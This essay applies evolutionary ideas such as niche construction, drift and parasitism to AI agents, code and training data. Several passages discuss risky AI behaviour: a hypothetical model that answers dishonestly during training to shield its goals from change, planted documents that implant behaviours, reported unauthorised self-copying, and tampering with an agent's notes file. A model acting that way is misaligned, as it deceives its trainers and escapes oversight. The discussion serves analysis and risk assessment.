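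## Codebases, websites and training data altered by AI agents

Agents write notes and skills for later sessions to read, but most of what a coding agent changes is the code itself. It edits the code to fix a bug or add a feature, and a different model may have to work on that code next year. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this makes coding agents niche constructors. Their main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which "reshapes the codebases it operates on" and so opens up new possibilities for its own later work. Their other examples are agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw that give robots new skills, which the agents can then use, and agents that made 110 improvements in 12 hours to the training code of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's project to train a small language model from scratch.

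Baciak and colleagues also limit their claim. They believe the release of ChatGPT reorganised the AI industry, but they don't think niche construction has. The agents change their surroundings but not their own architecture, training procedure or goals. The examples are observations, not experiments, and other theories might explain them equally well. They write that economic and institutional pressures determine how well an AI system does, "not natural selection in the strict sense". This last limit matters most because two of the three criteria for niche construction concern selection and its results.

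### Does the edited code favour one model over another?

Coding agents clearly meet the first criterion, a significant change to the environment. Making later work easier is not enough for the second, which concerns selection. Suppose a company uses model A, and model B is its rival. These invented figures show how often each would solve the company's tasks:

| State of the codebase | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
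|---|---|---|---|
| Before A works on it | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| After A adds tests and clear names | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| After A rewrites it in its own style | 72% | 54% | 18 points |

The tests and clear names help both models, so the company has the same reason to prefer A as before. Only the rewrite in A's own style changes how A compares with the other model. An experimenter could find out which happens in practice by saving the codebase before and after an agent works on it and giving both versions to several models. Baciak and colleagues' observations don't include this comparison.

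Their mathematics also leaves out this link. They define an AI system's fitness as a weighted sum of its capability, the trust institutions place in it, its affordability and its compliance with national rules. The weights depend on where the system is deployed, so a European bank might give most weight to trust and a Californian start-up to capability. But a system's past work can't change the weights, and in that respect the formula resembles the pair of equations Lewontin wanted to replace.

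### Whole models as the units that evolve

The third criterion requires a population that evolves in response, so applying it means identifying the members of that population. Dalla Riva treats whole models as the units that evolve and training as their development, and names four conditions under which selection can act on models. New models must inherit much of their structure from earlier ones, through their weights, architecture, training recipe or data. Lineages must differ, developers must be more likely to build on the successful ones, and success must depend on the performance of the model as a whole.

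Dalla Riva also distinguishes the text on which a model learns to predict the next word from the benchmarks, customers and uses that determine which models developers keep and build on. Code written by agents can change both of these environments. If it enters the training text, it changes how the next model develops, much as a different diet changes a growing animal, whether or not models compete. It alters selection if it changes which model does best on customers' code.

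The difference matters for animals because the effects of diet mostly end with the individual. But when developers fine-tune a model, the new version starts with whatever the earlier one learned, so a population of models can change in response to altered code without selection. This might satisfy the wording of the third criterion, but a pond changes beavers through selection.

A small experiment shows the two environments working together. Dalla Riva trained tiny language models on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and varied the share of the training code that kept its brackets. The models were scored on whether they predicted valid code better than the same code with its brackets scrambled. Models trained only on code without brackets scored −0.002, essentially zero. The score was 0.46 when a tenth of the code had brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. Dalla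 Riva then let a population of models evolve. Each model inherited its parent's recipe with small changes, and models with higher scores left more offspring. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

So selection among whole models can change what later models learn from. But people wrote the Lisp code and the test, and neither changed during the experiment. Niche construction would require the models to alter the code or the test. It would also fit poorly with Dalla Riva's theory, which assumes that tasks stay roughly constant while selection acts and that a model's fitness doesn't depend on which other models are present. Dalla Riva acknowledges this and says that solving it would require a second set of equations for how models change the world, which the paper doesn't attempt.

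Network architectures are another possible unit. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, collected 935 experiments from 161 publications in which researchers removed or altered part of a network. Among the 568 that removed a component, 68% of the changes did harm and 13% helped, whereas 1% to 6% of mutations help in the organisms Spiro used for comparison. In this picture, human researchers are the environment that selects architectures. Spiro predicts that researchers who rely on AI tools may settle on the architectures those tools can best evaluate, which would be niche construction through people. The statistics are weaker evidence of evolution, because removing a part from almost any well-made machine usually makes it worse. Spiro accepts that the pattern of harm alone could reflect this.

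### Systems that change their own inputs

Machine-learning researchers have studied similar feedback under other names. A news site might judge its recommendation system by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can improve by learning more about its users, or by changing who uses the site and what they like in ways that make their clicks easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second process in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Distributional shift is any change over time in the data a system receives, such as when a program trained to predict crashes in summer is first used in snow. The shift is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. It can be desirable, as when an effective collision alarm reduces the number of collisions.

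A system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever doing so would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive *hidden* if the learning method would not lead the system to act on it, and *revealed* if it would. They tested for revealed incentives with a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. They wanted the learner to consider only the present round, which means it should never cooperate. But a learner that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

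Ordinary training almost never led to cooperation. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The learners then often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward was unchanged, and training on the present round still pushed each learner towards defecting, but selection among the learners favoured those that had made their own next round better.

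The formula for the higher dam explains this result, with b equal to 1, c equal to 0.5, and k the share of the benefit that returns to the cooperator. A learner that stays in its own copy of the game receives the full benefit of its earlier cooperation, so k is 1 and cooperators lead by 0.5. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the game, so that each benefits from what a different learner did. This brings k close to zero, cooperators trail by about 0.5, and cooperation falls almost to the level of ordinary training. With only ten learners and selection after every round, however, cooperation persisted in as many as 20% of moves, possibly because in such a small population the next occupant is often a copy of the last, just as a beaver's neighbours are often its relatives.

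Learning without selection can also reveal the incentive. A simple learning method with no population cooperated persistently in three of five runs, because its previous move was usually the same as its current one and it credited the current move with the reward earned by the previous one.

The team also simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, 20 recommendation systems became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only among systems that were right more than 60% of the time, apparently because weaker ones could not exploit their effect on users. Context swapping didn't solve the problem here, although it had in the simple game. The simulation was built so that recommendations change users,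 so it shows how selection could exploit such an effect but not how strong the effect is on real websites.

### Performative prediction

Performative prediction describes the same feedback in a form that allows exact results. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an act, such as making a promise (see the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

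Their theory starts from a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that result when a model with weights θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on an observation z, its average error in use is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The weights appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Developers usually cope by retraining, which fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

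θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error once in use.

Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same arithmetic fits a video site with two equally common kinds of video. Let X be 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second. The model predicts that viewers will finish a video with probability ½ + θX. The site promotes what the model rates highly, so the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ reflects the real difference between the two kinds and ε is the strength of the model's influence. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model fitted before it had any influence would have θ = 0.2 and predict that viewers finish 70% of videos of the first kind. Using the model raises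 the actual figure to 74%. Repeated retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted and actual figures are both 75%.

The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its exaggerated prediction pushes viewers' behaviour further from fifty-fifty, which makes that behaviour easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

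Retraining doesn't produce this exaggeration, because each round fits the model to the current viewers without accounting for how the model changes them. Selection could produce it if every model had its own site and developers copied the models with the lowest error. If many models share one site, only the exaggerating model makes the errors that exaggeration causes, while all of them benefit from more predictable viewers, so selection favours 0.25 again. The shared site has the same effect as context swapping. If this reasoning carries over to code, selection has more scope to favour a model that changes a codebase to suit its own habits when the codebase is private than when it is public.

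Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which repeated retraining converges. Here ε is the most the data can move for a given change in the weights, β is the most the slope of the error can change, and γ is the least curvature of the error. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges whenever ε is smaller than γ/β. Above that limit, it can fail to converge. For example, if drivers avoid every road forecast to be jammed and crowd onto every road forecast to be clear, each round of retraining reverses the forecast, and it never settles.

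Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can cope with a much stronger influence if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. On the video site this part, the stable signal, might be a video's quality, q. Viewing time is then q plus r times the predicted time, where r is the strength of the model's influence. If training also penalises large predictions by an amount δ, retraining gives

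fₜ₊₁ = (q + r·fₜ) / (1 + δ)

With r = 3 and no penalty, predictions that start from zero grow to q, 4q, 13q and so on. With a penalty of δ = 6, they settle at q/(1 + δ − r), a quarter of q. These predictions are too small, but they still rank the videos by quality, even though the model influences viewing three times as strongly as quality does.

This ranking depends on every video responding equally to the model. Suppose one video has quality 1 and doesn't respond to promotion, while another has quality 0.8 and responds with r = 3. Their predictions settle at 0.14 and 0.20, so the worse video ranks higher. Hardt notes that when influence is unequal, the stable point need not follow quality. For code, whether a program passes its tests is a plausible stable signal, since the result doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Readability is less reliable, because programmers who read a lot of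 model-written code may come to prefer its style.

The original theory also has no equivalent of ecological inheritance. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two times produces the same data, but a codebase contains the work of every earlier model. Hardt allows the source of the data to change from round to round. The effect of the starting point still gradually fades with retraining, as long as the model's influence is small enough relative to the penalty.

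Developers now also build such feedback into language models on purpose. In what Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) call self-evolving systems, the current model guides the creation and selection of the data that train its next version. *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, their paper, examines how uncertainty builds up in these loops. An estimate that is slightly off produces slightly different data, which carry the error into the next estimate. If each round passes on 80% of the previous error and adds a fresh sampling error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the total error rises to about 1.67. A 95% interval based only on the fresh error would then contain the right value only about 76% of the time. In the paper's experiments, which included a router that learns from the language-model responses it chooses to sample, standard methods could also greatly understate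 the uncertainty.

### Models trained on the output of earlier models

AI output already feeds back into training data on a large scale. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that machine translation produced much of the public web. In documented cases, more than 98% of the data leading developers use to shape a model's conduct after initial training is synthetic. Training repeatedly on model output can cause *model collapse*, in which rare abilities disappear first and each generation moves closer to the most common behaviour of the one before.

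Several researchers had compared this to genetic drift, the chance loss of gene variants in a small population, and Gilestro tested the comparison. The simplest version represents what a model knows as a list of items, each with a frequency. A child model sees n samples of its parent's output and adopts the frequencies it finds there. This is exactly the standard model of drift in population genetics. Diversity H, the chance that two random draws are different items, falls as

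Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

on average. With 200 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations. Rare items go much sooner. An item with a frequency of one in a thousand has an 82% chance of being absent from the first 200 samples, and an item that is absent is lost.

Trained networks matched the drift model's predictions only approximately. Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they collapsed more slowly than predicted but also preserved false items. A network that generates images of handwritten digits was biased towards its most common outputs and collapsed faster, from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding a single adjustable bias to the drift model, which therefore remains useful as a baseline for measuring how each type of network differs.

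Adding real data works like immigration. If m verified real samples join the n inherited ones in each generation, and m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether there are two hundred inherited samples or two million. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing most of its genetic diversity.

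Protecting a particular rare item takes far more real samples. If an item appears once in 10,000 real samples, adding 10,000 of them gives only a 63% chance of including it, and it can still vanish when the next model samples the mixture. Gilestro connects this to an earlier finding that about 250 planted documents can instil a rare behaviour in models with anywhere from 600 million to 13 billion weights. A coding agent's odd habit, repeated across a few hundred public files, might reach later models in the same way, although the planted documents, unlike ordinary code, were designed to influence models.

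Drift complicates the claim about niche construction because it changes a population without making any model fitter than another. If later models write less varied code because earlier models filled the training data with similar code, chance loss could fully explain the change. Distinguishing drift from selection would require several lineages that train on the same mixture. The lineages should lose the same rare items under selection but different ones under drift.

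Gilestro and Dalla Riva also give the same text different roles. For Dalla Riva, a model's published writing is part of the world that later models must represent. For Gilestro, it is how a parent model passes on information, so it plays the role of DNA in a sperm or an egg. Unlike a dam, code can become a means of inheritance. Code in a private repository is only part of the environment while nobody trains on it, but it also becomes a means of inheritance once developers add it to a training set.

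Self-training is the closest case so far to Dawkins's condition. Different weights produce different answers, and if a developer trains a model's successor on the answers that pass a check, the successor inherits the dispositions that produced them. The benefit stays within the lineage as long as the answers remain private. Selection would also need rival lineages, so that one model's good answers lead to more successors than another's. Public code meets the condition much less well, because any developer can train on it, which spreads a model's habits to its competitors.

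### Influencing successors on purpose

In the cases so far, no model needed to understand that it was influencing later ones. A language model that can reason in writing might also influence them on purpose. Training changes a model according to the answers it gives, so a model that understood this could choose its answers to influence later versions of itself.

A hypothetical model in training believes one answer is right but can tell that the training rewards another. It reasons that the honest answer would earn no reward, so training would weaken its honesty, while the rewarded answer would leave that honesty intact for its successors. It therefore gives the rewarded answer. A model with a bad goal could protect that goal by the same reasoning.

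A beaver's dam may help its grandchildren, but the beaver can build it without any idea of grandchildren. Dam building persists because the genes behind it left more copies over many generations. A model that reasons about its successors could try to influence them the first time it thinks of doing so, without any such history. Selection would have eliminated beaver lineages whose building backfired, but it hasn't tested the model's plan. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so a model that gives the expected answer to protect its honesty may only learn to give expected answers.

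Written reasoning would also be uncertain evidence of such an aim. If the model in the example wrote down this argument and then gave the expected answer, the argument might have influenced the answer or merely accompanied it. Similar behaviour can also arise without reasoning. In Krueger and colleagues' game, each learner's strategy was a single number and the learners could not reason, yet selection led them to give up immediate reward for more in their own next round. Reading a model's reasoning would never reveal behaviour that arose this way. Comparing what a model does when its answers will and will not affect its training could reveal the behaviour whether or not reasoning produced it.

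## Viruses that steer caterpillars and texts that spread through models

Some genes have their effects through another living animal, rather than through materials like the wood beavers build with or the sand mice dig in. Dawkins gave these cases far more space in his 1982 book than he gave dams or webs. In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett finds that cuckoos appear on more than five times as many of the book's pages as spider webs, and parasites on more than ten times as many.

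The earlier question was whether an agent's notes belong to the model as a burrow belongs to a mouse. But if a line of text changes what a model does, and people or agents copy the line as a result, the text may be more like a parasite and the model like its host.

### Genes that act through another animal

In a caddis larva, a gene affects nerve cells, and the nerve cells affect which stones the larva picks up. Dawkins's reasoning also applies when the gene and the nerve cells are in different bodies. Animals with rabies, for example, tend to bite more, and their saliva carries the virus. Biting doesn't help the sick animal, but it plausibly spreads the virus. If variants of the virus differ in how much biting they cause, the biting is a phenotype of the virus's genes.

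A cuckoo chick never enters the body of the reed warbler that feeds it, so it can influence the warbler only through what the warbler sees and hears. Cuckoo chicks in Spain have orange mouths, and when experimenters dyed the mouths of rufous bush chat chicks orange, their parents brought more food. Reed warblers in England did not respond to the same dye, but they brought more food when they heard recordings of begging cuckoo chicks, whatever was in the nest. Dawkins called such influence "action at a distance" and saw no sensible reason to deny that cuckoo genes have effects in a warbler's body.

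The feeding experiments show how a chick influences its host, but they don't link that influence to a particular cuckoo gene. Biologists found clearer evidence of such a link in a virus.

### One virus gene and where caterpillars die

Baculoviruses infect insects, mostly caterpillars. Healthy gypsy moth caterpillars feed in the leaves at night and spend the day in bark crevices or on the ground, where birds are less likely to find them. Infected caterpillars climb to the top of the tree and die there. Their bodies then liquefy and release millions of virus particles, which rain washes onto the leaves below. German foresters call this *Wipfelkrankheit*, or treetop disease.

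In *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype* (2011), Hoover, Grove and colleagues tested whether a virus gene called *egt* causes the climbing. The gene codes for an enzyme that disables the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. The team used six versions of the virus: two natural strains with a working gene, two in which they had disrupted the gene by inserting a different one, and two in which they had put the working gene back. They infected newly moulted caterpillars and kept each one in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb.

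Caterpillars infected with either natural strain died high in the bottle. Those infected with a strain whose gene had been disrupted behaved the same way at first, but late in the infection they went back to the bottom and died there. Restoring the gene restored the climbing, which rules out other damage done while disrupting the gene as the reason the climbing stopped. The result is also more precise than the one from burrowing mice, where the stretch of DNA that lengthened the burrow is long enough to contain many genes.

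It is less clear how the gene works. Yong (2011), in *Liquefying virus uses one gene to make caterpillars climb*, reports Hoover's idea that caterpillars naturally climb before they moult, and that the virus disables just enough hormone to cause the climb without the moult. But Hoover and colleagues also mention that infected caterpillars might stay well enough to keep looking for leaves.

Something like the second explanation seems to hold in another species, the beet armyworm. Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, found that armyworms lived for 74 to 76 hours on average when their virus had a working *egt* gene, and about 65 hours when most of the gene was missing. Those with the damaged virus died before the climbing normally starts. So the gene seems to keep armyworms alive long enough to climb, while something else makes them climb. An earlier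 experiment that Han and colleagues describe suggests that light guides the climb, since infected armyworms died at the top of the jar when lit from above and at the bottom when lit from below.

Not every baculovirus needs *egt* to make caterpillars climb. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* lists two viruses in which deleting the gene reduced climbing and two in which it did not change the caterpillars' behaviour. This doesn't weaken the 2011 result, because a gene "for" a trait only has to make a difference in a given context, but it means *egt* is a gene for climbing only in some pairs of virus and host.

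The experiment tested the first half of Dawkins's condition, but it could not test the second half, whether climbing spreads the gene, because each bottle held a single caterpillar with no others to infect. The gene may also have spread because bigger caterpillars produce more virus wherever they die. According to the overview *Baculoviruses*, infected caterpillars that do not moult grow larger than normal, and each milligram of caterpillar can yield 10 million or more of the virus's protective packages.

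For selection to favor the gene that causes climbing, any benefit has to return to the version of the virus that carries it. Suppose one caterpillar carries two versions, one with the gene and one without. The climb spreads both equally, so k, the share of the benefit that goes only to carriers, is zero within that caterpillar. But if most caterpillars catch the virus from a single source, nearly all the particles in each one are the same version, and k is close to one.

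*The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity* reports that baculoviruses apparently acquired *egt* from an ancestral insect host. An insect could pass the gene on only if it survived to breed, but the virus spreads from the host's liquefied corpse, so selection could then favour effects of the gene that kill the host.

### A second gene that depends on the climb

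The same caterpillars also serve as an example of niche construction. Hamblin and Tanaka (2013), in *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae*, model how climbing and liquefying, which depend on different virus genes, could have evolved together. They compare viruses by R₀, the average number of caterpillars that one infected caterpillar goes on to infect when all the others are healthy. If only the virus kills caterpillars, their formula simplifies to

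R₀ = β₁ / (δ + θ + λ) + [λ / (δ + θ + λ)] · β₂ / (δ + τ)

The first term counts infections from the corpse while it is intact, which occur at the rate β₁, and the second counts those after it liquefies, which occur at the rate β₂. Corpses liquefy at the rate λ, and predators remove them at the rate δ. Virus is lost to soil and bark at the rate θ from intact corpses and τ from liquefied ones.

Hamblin and Tanaka's starting values per day are β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 1, θ = 0.25, τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. Let λ be 1, and suppose that liquefying high in the tree raises β₂ by half and halves τ, while liquefying low down halves β₂ and raises τ by half. Ignoring a smaller effect of height on intact corpses, the results are:

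| What the virus does to the caterpillar | R₀ |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.7 |
| Makes it climb | 1.7 |
| Liquefies it | 1.5 |
| Both | 8.1 |

Liquefying a caterpillar near the ground is slightly worse for the virus than leaving it intact, but liquefying it high up is much better. Once a virus makes its hosts climb, selection therefore favours genes for liquefying them. Hamblin and Tanaka call this niche construction because one trait changes the selection that acts on another.

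A geneticist could describe the same numbers in standard theory by saying that one gene's value depends on the presence of another. The model also only shows that the two traits could have evolved this way for some values of the rates. But it fits well with an answer to Turner's paradox about the termite mound that assigns phenotypes to particular alleles. The climb is a phenotype of *egt* and also part of the environment of the liquefying genes.

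### Reproducers that borrow their machinery

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers into three kinds, which the LessWrong post *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises. *Simple* reproducers, such as bacteria, can reproduce by themselves and are not made of smaller things that can. *Collective* reproducers, such as beavers, can also reproduce by themselves but are made of cells that reproduce too. *Scaffolded* reproducers, such as viruses and genes, depend on machinery that isn't their own. A virus, for example, cannot copy itself without a cell. Godfrey-Smith presents these as idealised types. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and descend from free-living bacteria, lie somewhere between simple and scaffolded.

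In Godfrey-Smith's sense, an AI agent's weights, harness text and notes are all scaffolded reproducers, because people or programs have to copy them. This sense of "scaffolded" is unrelated to the software scaffold around a model. The category is too broad to distinguish the parts of an agent, but it helps explain why things that depend on others to copy them can still evolve.

The LessWrong post extends the scheme from reproduction to action. A *scaffolded agent* would be something that achieves its goals only by using "agentic machinery" that belongs to something else. The post excludes a person using a hammer, because a person has hands and a brain that can find and use many different tools for many different goals, whereas a virus can only drift until it meets the right kind of cell. A bare language model is an agent without a goal, while a scaffolded agent is a goal that lacks the means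 to pursue it. For example, the prompt "find the cheapest flight to Lisbon" does nothing until it is given to a model with a browser, which can then book the flight.

The post is exploratory and suggests "optimizer" as a more cautious word than "agent", which may not fit such a thing. It seems best to keep its idea separate from Godfrey-Smith's, because having a goal and being copied are different properties. The flight request has a goal, but nobody copies it, while the line about starting the database may spread to a dozen projects without having a goal. One reader commented that scaffolded agents seem a bit like viruses, but this is accurate only for a text that has both properties, so that the model's actions in response produce more copies of the text.

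### When the genome and the phenotype change places

Hintze's self-replicating language models, which are far too small to hold a conversation, show that it matters a great deal which part gets copied. In the arrangement described earlier, the genome is the string of text a model emits, and each generation builds its weights from scratch. In another, the string is a program that copies the parent's weights and changes a few of them at random, and each child writes its own string from the weights it received.

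| | String as genome | Weights as genome |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to the child | the string | the weights |
| Made afresh each generation | the weights, by training | the string, by sampling |
| A typing error in the string | the child inherits it | it disappears |
| A random change in the weights | it disappears unless it alters the string | the child inherits it |

This applies the pine-needle test twice to text and weights, neither of which is a genome by nature. If the coding agent's company keeps the same weights and copies notes between projects, the notes act as the genome, and what the model does after reading them is their phenotype.

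Hintze's models evolved with the string as their genome. A population of 100 began with a replicator that copied its string exactly only 5.5% of the time. All members received the same amount of computing, and those that copied themselves accurately using little computing left more offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of copies were exact. Two mutations in the text accounted for the improvement. One made the network wider and the other made it learn faster, so selection on a text had improved the network that the text produced.

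The criterion for selecting parents mattered greatly. In an earlier run, Hintze selected parents only for how quickly they replicated. A mutant that barely trained its network filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Evolution worked poorly when the weights served as the genome. Hintze had the models play a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and ran 400 populations for up to 5,000 generations. The first ancestor played half the rounds correctly, and its surviving descendants averaged only 57% to 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because the random changes usually broke the copying program. Twelve populations survived because they stopped mutating, after an error turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, which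 the computer ignores. These lineages then copied themselves perfectly and could no longer adapt.

Hintze also had a small but real language model, with 600 million weights, train a new "child" network on text it generated. After two billion tokens, most of the copies of the genome that the child produced worked. On tests of knowledge and skill, however, the child's advantage over guessing was only about a third of its parent's, although producing it had taken two days on an expensive chip. A short text passes between models much more easily than a model's abilities do. A text that works on existing models can spread without a new model being built, as a virus spreads by using living cells.

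### Texts that use models to spread

People already spread texts written for models. They publish skills, and they can copy each other's personas, which are texts that describe a character for a model to play.

Such texts easily meet the first half of Dawkins's condition, as the instruction files did when agents with unchanged weights began using a package tool mentioned in the files. A test modelled on Hoover and colleagues' experiment would delete a line, check that the behaviour stops, and then restore it. This last step is worth adding to a swap experiment, because deleting part of a prompt can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the deleted content.

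The second half requires the behaviour to produce more copies of the same text. If developers copy the line about the package tool because it saves them time, they are choosing it much as silk breeders choose cocoons. The text would be more like a virus if the model's response itself led to new copies, whether or not anybody found the text useful. For instance, the model might repeat the text in places where other agents would read it.

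Whether it spread would depend on the same kind of count as R₀. Suppose that n sessions read each copy, that a fraction p of these leave a lasting new copy, and that a fraction u of the new copies lose the feature that gets them copied. Then

R = n·p·(1 − u)

With 50 readers per copy, p = 2% and u = 20%, R is 0.8 and the text dies out. At p = 3%, R is 1.2 and the text spreads, although it has no lasting effect on 97% of the sessions that read it. A developer who tested it on 20 sessions would have about an even chance of seeing no lasting effect.

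In Hintze's lineages, one genome carried a short story that the model copied but never used. Over 300 steps the story lost its title, words became garbled, and its length fell from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. If many models and people copied a persona, the lines that get it copied could likewise survive while the others changed or vanished, including any safeguards its first writer had added.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which whole AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted, and others in which they copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws. They add that this behaviour did not itself evolve. Prompts and personas are much easier to copy than weights, and easier to vary because anyone can reword them.

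### Tampering with what an agent keeps outside

Spurrett notices that Dawkins considers only two ways to manipulate an animal. A parasite can act inside the body, like a drug, or it can send signals through the senses. If part of an animal's thinking takes place outside its body, as Clark and Chalmers argue, a parasite could interfere with that part directly.

Spurrett imagines reed warblers that count their feeding trips by placing a marker in the nest after each one, and stop when there are three. Cuckoo chicks already throw eggs out of the nest. If a chick also threw out a marker, the warbler would make another trip, even though nothing had entered its brain and it had perceived the number of markers correctly.

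Real spiders come close to this. A web does some of a spider's sensing, since its threads carry vibrations differently depending on their thickness and tension. Some jumping spiders that hunt other spiders climb onto the web and make vibrations that provoke a full attack from small spiders but only a cautious inspection from larger ones. Some also advance faster when wind shakes the web and hides their steps. These hunters can exploit the web whether or not it is part of the spider's mind, which remains contentious.

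An agent's notes file is exposed in the same way. Anyone who can edit it can change what the agent does without altering the model, even if the model reads the file correctly. Training the model to recognise deceptive messages may not help much, because a false line in the file looks like the agent's own record rather than a message from a stranger.

Sterelny thought that shared resources were fairly safe from such tampering. A subway map has many users and many copies, so changing it to mislead a particular passenger would take a lot of effort, and somebody would probably notice. Spurrett replies that a ship at sea may have only one chart, and that the owner of a casino or a phone app controls everything the customer sees. By Sterelny's argument, a widely read public skill should be safer than a private notes file with one reader. But this protection depends on readers comparing copies and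 objecting to errors. Agents that load a skill and follow it provide little protection, however many there are.

Spurrett also predicts that, in general, a form of manipulation will probably occur if it gives its producer a net benefit and some process of selection can find it. Companies can find manipulations by running experiments on their users, so they don't need to wait for mutations. The prediction is hard to test, because one can always explain a missing manipulation by saying that selection couldn't find it. It is still a reasonable warning for anyone who gives an agent a memory that others can write to.

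### Breeders and open environments

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, a distinction directly relevant to texts that spread. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, when selection arises in an open environment, selfish replication reliably leads to "cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. One example is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs competed for memory and processing time without human oversight. It produced parasites and then parasites of those parasites.

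*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why the three researchers doubt that breeding AI is the safe alternative, even though farmers still control their cows. Breeders selected animals for traits that didn't affect human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken it. The researchers also warn that any imperfect control favours whatever escapes it. Suppose one in a thousand copies of a harmful text is resistant to a filter, which removes half of the resistant copies and 99% of the others. After one round, nearly 5% of the remaining copies are resistant, and after two rounds about 71% are.

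The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that blind evolution would be dangerous but thinks AI is nowhere near it. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the benchmarks used to select which agents reproduce. Chess programs became far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had objected that many different people now copy and modify AI systems, and that platforms may select for "engagement, virality, or evasion of filters". Boudry answers that this is still breeding. He points out that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that companies make cigarettes addictive for human reasons.

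A human choice at each step doesn't settle whether users who pass on an engaging persona resemble dog breeders or the reed warblers that raise cuckoos. Reed warblers also choose, since they give the most food to the chick that begs most effectively, but they aren't breeders. Their choices spread genes that harm them because they respond to begging, which no longer indicates what it used to. Which comparison fits users depends on whether they would still want the persona if they knew all its effects.

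In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that a breeder of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. A system that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but would fail about a hundred times in a million uses. This holds however firmly people control which systems get copied. They also invoke the precautionary principle and argue for acting on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This argument is less persuasive, since one pessimistic expert could then justify almost any restriction.

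Boudry expects escaped AI to lead to a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is some reassurance about extinction, but individual hosts can still be badly harmed. Reed warblers have survived as a species even though cuckoos cause some pairs to lose entire broods.

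Rana and Singh (2026) say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. They want risk assessments to examine the system around a model as well as the model. For spreading texts, one possible measurement is the reproduction number R, calculated separately for copies people chose to make and copies agents made unprompted. If R for the unprompted copies alone is above 1, the text can keep spreading after people stop choosing to copy it.

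## AI systems as products and partners of people

Every comparison so far has treated the agent's weights, harness text or notes as the gene. But people designed and paid for nearly all of these parts, and people have genes of their own. If the engineer corresponds to the beaver, the model, the harness and the notes file are all parts of the dam.

### Culture as an extended phenotype of human genes

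Dawkins ruled out this reading with the example of the architect, whose buildings do nothing to spread the alleles behind their design. Baumard, André and colleagues (2023), in *The gene's-eye view of culture*, disagree with him. They count make-up, houses, writing and political constitutions as extended phenotypes of human genes, because people make them to get food, status, partners and allies. They do not discuss AI, but their argument would cover an engineer who writes a harness for a salary and the respect of colleagues, much as it covers a mason who builds a house.

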